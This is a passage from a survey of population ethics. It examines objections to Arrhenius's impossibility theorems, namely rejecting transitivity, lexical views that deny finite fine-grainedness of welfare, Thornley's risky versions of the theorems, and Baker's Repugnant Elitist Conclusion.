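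*Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* gives this reply for the Mere Addition Paradox, because it is simpler than the later theorems. The three populations are a hundred people at welfare level 90, a hundred at 91 with 10,000 others at 1, and 10,100 at 2. On the judgements that produce the paradox, each is worse than one of the others. This violates the paper's Maximality condition, that any set of populations contains at least one that is not worse than any other in the set. Someone who gives up transitivity must therefore also accept that, whichever of the three we pick, we could have picked a better one.

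A critic might answer that what matters is which population we ought to choose, and that choices need not be transitive. Arrhenius agrees that choices need not be transitive, partly because of an example from Parfit. It may be permissible for a woman to have a child with a mild disability rather than no child, and to have no child rather than the same child without the disability. But if she has all three options, it seems wrong to have the child with the disability.

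So Arrhenius gives most of his conditions for choice a different form, in which if choosing one population in a situation is wrong, choosing a certain other one is wrong too. He adds a fourth option to the three above, say 10,100 people at 3. Choosing to have everyone at 2 is then wrong, since everyone could have been at 3. If that is wrong, so is choosing the unequal population, which has a lower total and average than everyone at 2. If that is wrong, so is choosing the hundred excellent lives at 90, since those people would be better off in the unequal population. And if that is wrong, so is choosing the 10,100 poor lives at 3. Every option is now wrong, which conflicts with the philosopher Jan Österberg's requirement that in any situation a person must be able to act without doing wrong.

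Arrhenius states that the sixth theorem can be rebuilt for choices in the same way, but without transitivity, Non-Elitism no longer implies Condition β. One could assume a version of Condition β for choices directly, but then the pin-prick objection would apply again. The alternative is to include every intermediate population among the options. That means 13 populations in the small example with levels 4 to 1, and an astronomical number if a hundred people are lowered from level 90. Non-Elitism must also hold whatever other options are available. An opponent could say that it holds only when we compare two populations by themselves. Arrhenius allows that Dominance Addition may fail for this sort of reason. It is less clear why a further option should matter to Non-Elitism, which concerns cases where one person loses slightly and any number of worse-off people gain.

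The more recent Additive Impossibility Result also does not assume transitivity, only that no series of improvements can lead back to where it began. It keeps General Non-Elitism as a premise.

### Rejecting Non-Elitism for what it implies

Someone who accepts transitivity but finds Inequality Aversion unbelievable can argue that Non-Elitism is false because it implies Inequality Aversion. In his dissertation, Arrhenius calls this move "disingenuous". He thinks a critic must find two populations that Non-Elitism ranks wrongly, or at least give a plausible reason why its ranking of them might be wrong, and he is fairly sure no such case exists.

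This is too strict a rule for when we may reject a condition. If Inequality Aversion is false and transitivity holds, then Non-Elitism must be wrong about some pair of populations, and we can know this without knowing which pair. Arrhenius is in a similar position himself. He makes the same demand on critics of General Non-Extreme Priority, which he also finds compelling in every pairwise case. But if transitivity holds, the conditions of the fourth theorem cannot all be true. So at least one of them must fail in some case, even if it seems right in every case we examine.

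The demand is more reasonable as a request for an explanation. Suppose a critic refuses to bring a hundred people down from 90 to 2, however many people would rise from 1 to 2. This critic must hold that, at some level from 90 down to 3, no number of gainers is enough to make up for one person's one-level loss against every permitted background. At level 90, one person would fall to 89 while each gainer rises 88 levels, from 1 to 89. At level 3, one person would fall to 2 while the others rise from 1 to 2. The gains there are small, but everyone involved has a poor life, and it is hard to see why that one person's loss would matter so much.

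Griffin suggested stopping at the point where deep relationships and the other goods he ranks highest disappear. This is the kind of reason Arrhenius asks for. But if neighbouring levels differ by no more than the pleasure of a gram of chocolate, it is hard to believe that all these goods are present at one level and missing at the next. A critic who finds Griffin's stopping point plausible has more reason to doubt that such small steps connect the best lives to the poorest.

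## Whether welfare divides into small steps

Non-Elitism supports a great loss for the best-off only if that loss can be divided into slight losses, each imposed by one trade in the finite series used to derive Condition β. This is possible if welfare has finite fine-grainedness, meaning that a finite series of slight differences links any two welfare levels. In *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, Carlson (2015) argued that Arrhenius had not adequately defended this assumption, and that without it even his strongest theorem fails. Thomas independently made much the same criticism.

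### Discreteness

Arrhenius relies on Discreteness, the claim that only finitely many welfare levels lie between any two, and on the claim that neighbouring levels differ only slightly. He contrasts Discreteness with Denseness, on which there is always another level between any two. He finds Denseness improbable, since he expects that if we kept looking for lives at levels in between, we would eventually find two with no level between them.

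He also argues that the theorem does not depend on this. If the levels are dense, we can select a discrete subset of them that is as fine-grained as we like. The five conditions are just as plausible for populations whose members are all at the selected levels. If no ranking of those populations satisfies the conditions, no ranking of all populations does either.

The argument works if welfare is like length. If the levels correspond to all the real numbers from 0 to 100, for example, we can select levels at intervals of 0.001 and get 100,001 of them, each slightly above the last. But an ordering can be dense, meaning that there is always another level between any two, and still have a gap. In one of Carlson's examples, the levels correspond to all the numbers below 0 and all those above 10, and a difference of 10 or more is not slight. Every discrete selection that includes levels from both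 parts must therefore contain a step that is not slight.

### A lexical view that satisfies the conditions

An ordering can also be neither discrete nor dense. Suppose we represent each person's welfare by a pair of whole numbers (h, l), where h measures higher goods, such as love or autonomy, and l measures lower goods, such as sensual pleasure. To compare two lives, we look at h first, and at l only if h is the same. A difference in welfare is slight only if both lives have the same h.

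Every level then has a neighbour just above it and another just below, with no level in between. The level below (1, 0) is (1, −1), and below that is (1, −2). But however many such steps we take down from (1, 0), the first number, h, is still 1, so we never reach (0, 10). Infinitely many levels lie between the two. Arrhenius's doubt about endlessly fine grades of welfare therefore supports, at most, the claim that each level has neighbours, which is weaker than Discreteness.

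Thomas (2016) argues in *Topics in Population Ethics* that (1, 0) can stand for an excellent life, even though it contains only one unit of love. The numbers represent only the order of lives, and infinitely many levels separate (1, 0) from the neutral level (0, 0).

To rank populations, we compare their total h and use total l to break ties. This is a lexical view, since one life at (1, 0) outranks any number of lives at (0, 10). It satisfies all five conditions of the sixth theorem. In the examples below, (1, 0) is an excellent life, (−1, 0) is a terrible one, and q is any number of people.

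| Condition | Outcome ranked higher | Outcome ranked lower |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | two people at (0, 3): total (0, 6) | two people at (0, 2): total (0, 4) |
| General Non-Extreme Priority | one at (0, 2) and one at (1, 0): total (1, 2) | one at (0, 3) and one at (0, 1): total (0, 4) |
| Non-Elitism | two at (1, −1): total (2, −2) | one at (1, 0) and one at (0, 5): total (1, 5) |
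| Weak Non-Sadism | adding q people at (0, 1): (0, q) | adding one at (−1, 0): (−1, 0) |
| Weak Quality Addition | adding one at (1, 0): (1, 0) | adding one at (−1, 0) and q at (0, 1): (−1, q) |

Non-Elitism also holds when everyone has the same h. Carlson writes that any number of gainers is then enough. This is not quite right, because if one person loses 3 units of l and the others gain 1 each, three gainers are needed. But some number is always enough, and the same number works for every background population because the totals are sums.

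The five populations in the proof no longer form a cycle. If we replace level 90 with (1, 0), level −100 with (−1, 0) and levels 1 to 3 with (0, 1) to (0, 3), the totals of h are 1,100 for T, 1,090 for P, 100 for Q, and zero for R and S. R ranks above S on l, so the order from best to worst is T, P, Q, R, S. The comparison based on Condition β, that S is at least as good as T, therefore fails.

Carlson shows that the view also satisfies the conditions of the first, fourth and fifth theorems. The second and third use Inequality Aversion, which the view violates: if a hundred people fall from (1, 0) to (0, 2), no number of people rising from (0, 1) to (0, 2) can make up for their loss. But the pin-prick objection applies to this kind of trade, and Arrhenius's derivation of Inequality Aversion from Non-Elitism relies on finite fine-grainedness. The violation also does not show any preference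 for inequality. As Thomas points out, both this view and ordinary Total Utilitarianism add up welfare without regard to who has it, yet only Total Utilitarianism satisfies Inequality Aversion.

### The step that is not slight

Now suppose one person falls from (1, 0) to (0, 10) while n others rise from (0, 5) to (0, 10). The total changes from (1, 5n) to (0, 10n + 10). However large n is, the second outcome is worse, because the total of h falls from 1 to 0. The informal version of Non-Elitism does not cover this case, because the best-off person's loss is not slight.

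Selecting a discrete set of levels does not help Arrhenius. We could take (1, 0), (1, −1) and so on down to (1, −1,000), and then continue from (0, 1,000) down to (0, 10). Every step between these 1,992 levels is slight except the one from (1, −1,000) to (0, 1,000), where a person loses all their love or autonomy. Any other discrete selection that includes both (1, 0) and (0, 10) also contains a step at which h falls.

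Under the exact version of Non-Elitism, this step counts the same as any other because it is only one place in the numbering, so some number of people rising from (0, 999) to (0, 1,000) would have to make up for it. The exact conditions still contradict one another, but Non-Elitism is easier to deny when a single step can be this large. Arrhenius therefore needs a reason to think that no such gap exists between an excellent life and a poor one.

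### Lives that worsen gradually

Gaps have some intuitive support. Parfit imagined a choice between a century of ecstasy and an endless life with no pleasures except muzak and potatoes. He thought each day of the drab life would have some constant value for him, but no amount of this value could be as good as the century. If he is right, each day added to a short drab life improves it slightly, but no number of added days makes it as good as the century.

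As Carlson recognises, this conflicts with finite fine-grainedness only if all slight differences are roughly equal in size. Otherwise, a different finite series of slight improvements may connect the two welfare levels. For example, instead of adding days, we could improve the music a little at a time, then the food, then the company.

The best argument Thomas can find for small steps uses such a route. For a hedonist, a hundred years of intense pleasure followed by one neutral minute is a blissful life, and one minute of the same pleasure followed by a hundred neutral years is a drab one. Shortening the pleasure by a millisecond at a time leads from the first life to the second in about three trillion steps. It is hard to believe that any of these milliseconds makes more than a slight difference to the person's welfare. Thomas still thinks we cannot simply assume small steps, since denying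 them is surprising but not repugnant. He later published a version of this discussion as *Some Possibilities in Population Axiology* (2018).

A lexical theorist who rejects hedonism still faces a version of the problem. Thornley's *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology* distinguishes slight differences in welfare from slight differences in the facts of a life, such as one more second of pain. It is hard to deny that a finite series of slight factual changes could turn a wonderful life into one barely worth living. As with the sequence of days from excellent to drab, a lexical view then implies that the series contains two neighbouring lives, x and y, such that some number of lives like x is not worse than any number of lives like y.

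Even a single life like x is then not worse than any number of lives like y. Suppose that a million lives like y were better than one like x. If, as on the pair view, comparisons do not depend on unaffected people, two million would be better than two, three million better than three, and so on. For any number of lives like x, enough lives like y would then be better. So one extra second of pain can make a difference that no number of lives can make up for.

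The lexical theorist can answer that this second makes a great difference to welfare, because it is the point at which the life stops being meaningful or autonomous. Carlson suggests a more complex account, on which no single good is superior to the others. A very good life may need friendship, knowledge, freedom, the appreciation of beauty and several other goods together. Adding more of what an impoverished life already contains would never make it very good, and adding a new kind of good would arguably be more than a slight improvement. This explains why a life of nothing but mild pleasure can't match an excellent one, however long it lasts, but not why the first trace of friendship, perhaps a single short conversation, should be more than a slight improvement. If the person must instead have a certain amount of friendship, the same question arises about the last conversation needed to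 reach it.

Perhaps there is no sharp boundary between sufficient and insufficient welfare. Thomas describes a ranking that counts lives above some level of sufficiency, subtracts those far below zero, and breaks ties by total welfare. If the sufficiency level is 50, one person's fall from 51 to 50 can outweigh any number of people rising from 10 to 50, so Non-Elitism fails at that step. But if the boundary is vague, no particular step is a definite counterexample. Thomas compares this with the claim that shortening a tall tree by a millimetre never stops it being tall. Each instance seems plausible, but applying the claim enough times implies that even very short trees are tall.

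This response does not require gaps in welfare, and helps explain why Non-Elitism seems true in every case we examine. But on this response the condition is still false somewhere. The philosophers Toby Handfield and Wlodek Rabinowicz object that such a boundary remains hard to believe in, even if nobody can say exactly where it is.

Another possibility is that enough lives like y are incomparable with one life like x. Thornley replies that this would be an unusual kind of incomparability. If one job requires a minute more work each week than another, it is the worse job at the same salary. A pay rise might make the two incomparable, but a large enough rise would make it the better job. In contrast, no number of lives like y would be better than one life like x.

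Thornley does not conclude that we should abandon lexical views, because Total Utilitarianism has a boundary too. If we add pain one second at a time to a turbulent life whose highs just outweigh its lows, it eventually stops being worth living. The last life worth living in this series is better than any number of lives with one more second of pain, because it is good and they are not. This is a fair reply to someone who objects to every such boundary, but it is less useful against Non-Elitism, because Total Utilitarianism satisfies that condition even at the boundary. If one person falls from 1 to −1, two people rising from −2 to −1 are enough to make up for it.

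### Adding risk

In 2021, Thornley proved versions of all six theorems that do not require finite fine-grainedness. These versions are about how to rank prospects, which may lead to different populations with different probabilities. A great loss does not have to divide into small losses if we can instead raise the probability of suffering it in small steps.

The risky version of Non-Elitism uses a finite list of welfare levels from terrible to excellent, numbered in order. Some neighbouring levels may be far apart. For any levels a and c on this list, where a − 1 is higher than c, there are a number of people m and a probability p = 1/r, where r is a whole number, such that the second of these prospects is at least as good as the first:

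- a background population X, m people at c, and one person who has probability k of being at a − 1 and is otherwise at a;
- the same X, m people at a − 1, and one person who has probability k + p of being at a − 1 and is otherwise at a.

The same m and p must work for every k from 0 to 1 − p and for every X whose members all have welfare from c to a.

For example, let a be (1, 0), let a − 1 be (0, 10), and let c be (0, 5). Suppose that raising 50 people from c to a − 1 makes up for each one-in-a-thousand increase in the best-off person's chance of falling from a to a − 1. After a thousand such increases, the fall is certain and 50,000 people have gained, and by transitivity their gains make up for the loss. This restores the exact version of Non-Elitism even at the step that is not slight, and the rest of Arrhenius's proof can proceed.

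The increase in risk can be as small as we like, such as Thornley's example of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If we had tossed a coin with that chance of landing heads a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, the chance of even one head would be below 10⁻⁷³. The pair view still violates the risky condition if we rank prospects by the expected totals of h and l, because any increase in the chance of falling to (0, 10) lowers the expected total of h, and no gain in l can make up for that.

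A lexical theorist could accept this result, but would then have to hold that no number of people gaining in lower goods could justify the slightest added risk to one person's higher goods. That would make most of what people do for pleasure unjustifiable. Ignoring very small probabilities is not enough to avoid the problem. If we ignore anything below one in a trillion, the first few increases don't count, but one of them takes the risk past that threshold. No gain in lower goods would make up for that increase, even though it may be as tiny as the others.

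One could also deny that the ranking of prospects is transitive, but lexical theorists usually want to keep transitivity. Denying that there is any ranking of prospects would leave a population axiology with little practical use, since no real choice is certain to produce one particular population.

Thomas raises a related problem for Parfit, who held that many excellent lives are better than any number of much poorer ones, even though each additional poor life adds as much value as the last. Suppose one option gives a tiny chance of the excellent population and otherwise a poor population, while the other guarantees a poor population ten times as large as that one. If the guaranteed option is better when the chance is small enough, the advantage of the excellent lives is only some finite multiple of the advantage of the extra poor ones. Enough poor lives would then be better than the excellent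 population, which is the Repugnant Conclusion. To avoid this, the lexical theorist has to prefer the gamble however small the chance is, or reject this way of comparing differences in value.

### Baker's Repugnant Elitist Conclusion

Baker (2024), in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, argues against lexical views without relying on risk. He calls lives with very high welfare heavenly and those with very negative welfare hellish, while barely good and barely bad lives are just above and just below neutral. A good population is one that is better than no population at all, and a bad one is worse. He assumes transitivity, that adding a good life always makes things better and adding a bad one worse, and that unaffected people make no difference to a comparison. The argument has seven steps:

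1. Some number t of heavenly lives is better than any number of barely good lives.
2. For any number of barely bad lives, there is a number of barely good lives that would form a good population together with them.
3. If X and Y are good populations, X is better than Y, and Y together with a bad population Z is good, then X together with Z is also good.
4. So t heavenly lives together with any number of barely bad lives are a good population.
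5. However many hellish lives there are, enough barely bad lives would be worse.
6. If X and Y are bad populations, X is worse than Y, and X together with a good population Z is good, then Y together with Z is also good.
7. So t heavenly lives together with any number of hellish lives are a good population.

The last line is the Repugnant Elitist Conclusion. Step 1 is the lexical claim, and steps 3 and 6 follow from the background assumptions. The argument therefore depends on steps 2 and 5.

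For step 5, Baker imagines a series of lives that contain only pain. The first is long and agonising, and the last is one second of barely noticeable pain. Each life is either half a second shorter than the one before or very slightly less painful. If enough lives of agony were worse than any number of the mildest lives, then somewhere in the series even ten billion lives of one kind would be no worse than a single life of the kind just before it. Baker finds this incredible. He also rejects the idea that large numbers of the agonising lives and the mildest lives might always be incomparable, because the same problem would arise between neighbours in the series.

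Arrhenius's Elitist Conclusion concerns a slight gain for the best-off and larger losses for others in two populations of the same size. In Baker's Repugnant Elitist Conclusion, nobody gains or loses, and the comparison is between a mixed population existing and nobody existing. A theory can imply one conclusion without the other. Suppose we change the pair view so that h is never negative and hellish lives just have a very negative l, such as (0, −1,000). The changed view still satisfies Non-Elitism for slight losses, but one life at (1, 0) together with any number of hellish lives has a positive total h and is therefore good.

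The original pair view avoids this by rejecting step 5. Since a hellish life at (−1, 0) is worse than any number of lives at (0, −1), two hellish lives outweigh one at (1, 0). The drawback is that the view puts a boundary in the series of painful lives as well as one among good lives. It also still accepts step 4, because one life at (1, 0) and ten trillion at (0, −1) total (1, −10 trillion), which makes the population good. Baker considers it very counterintuitive even to deny that such a population is bad.

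The remaining option is to reject step 2. Baker shows that if barely good lives cannot always outweigh barely bad ones, then a population of barely good lives and just one barely bad life is never good, however many barely good lives it contains. He finds this hard to motivate for anyone who thinks each additional good life makes the world better.
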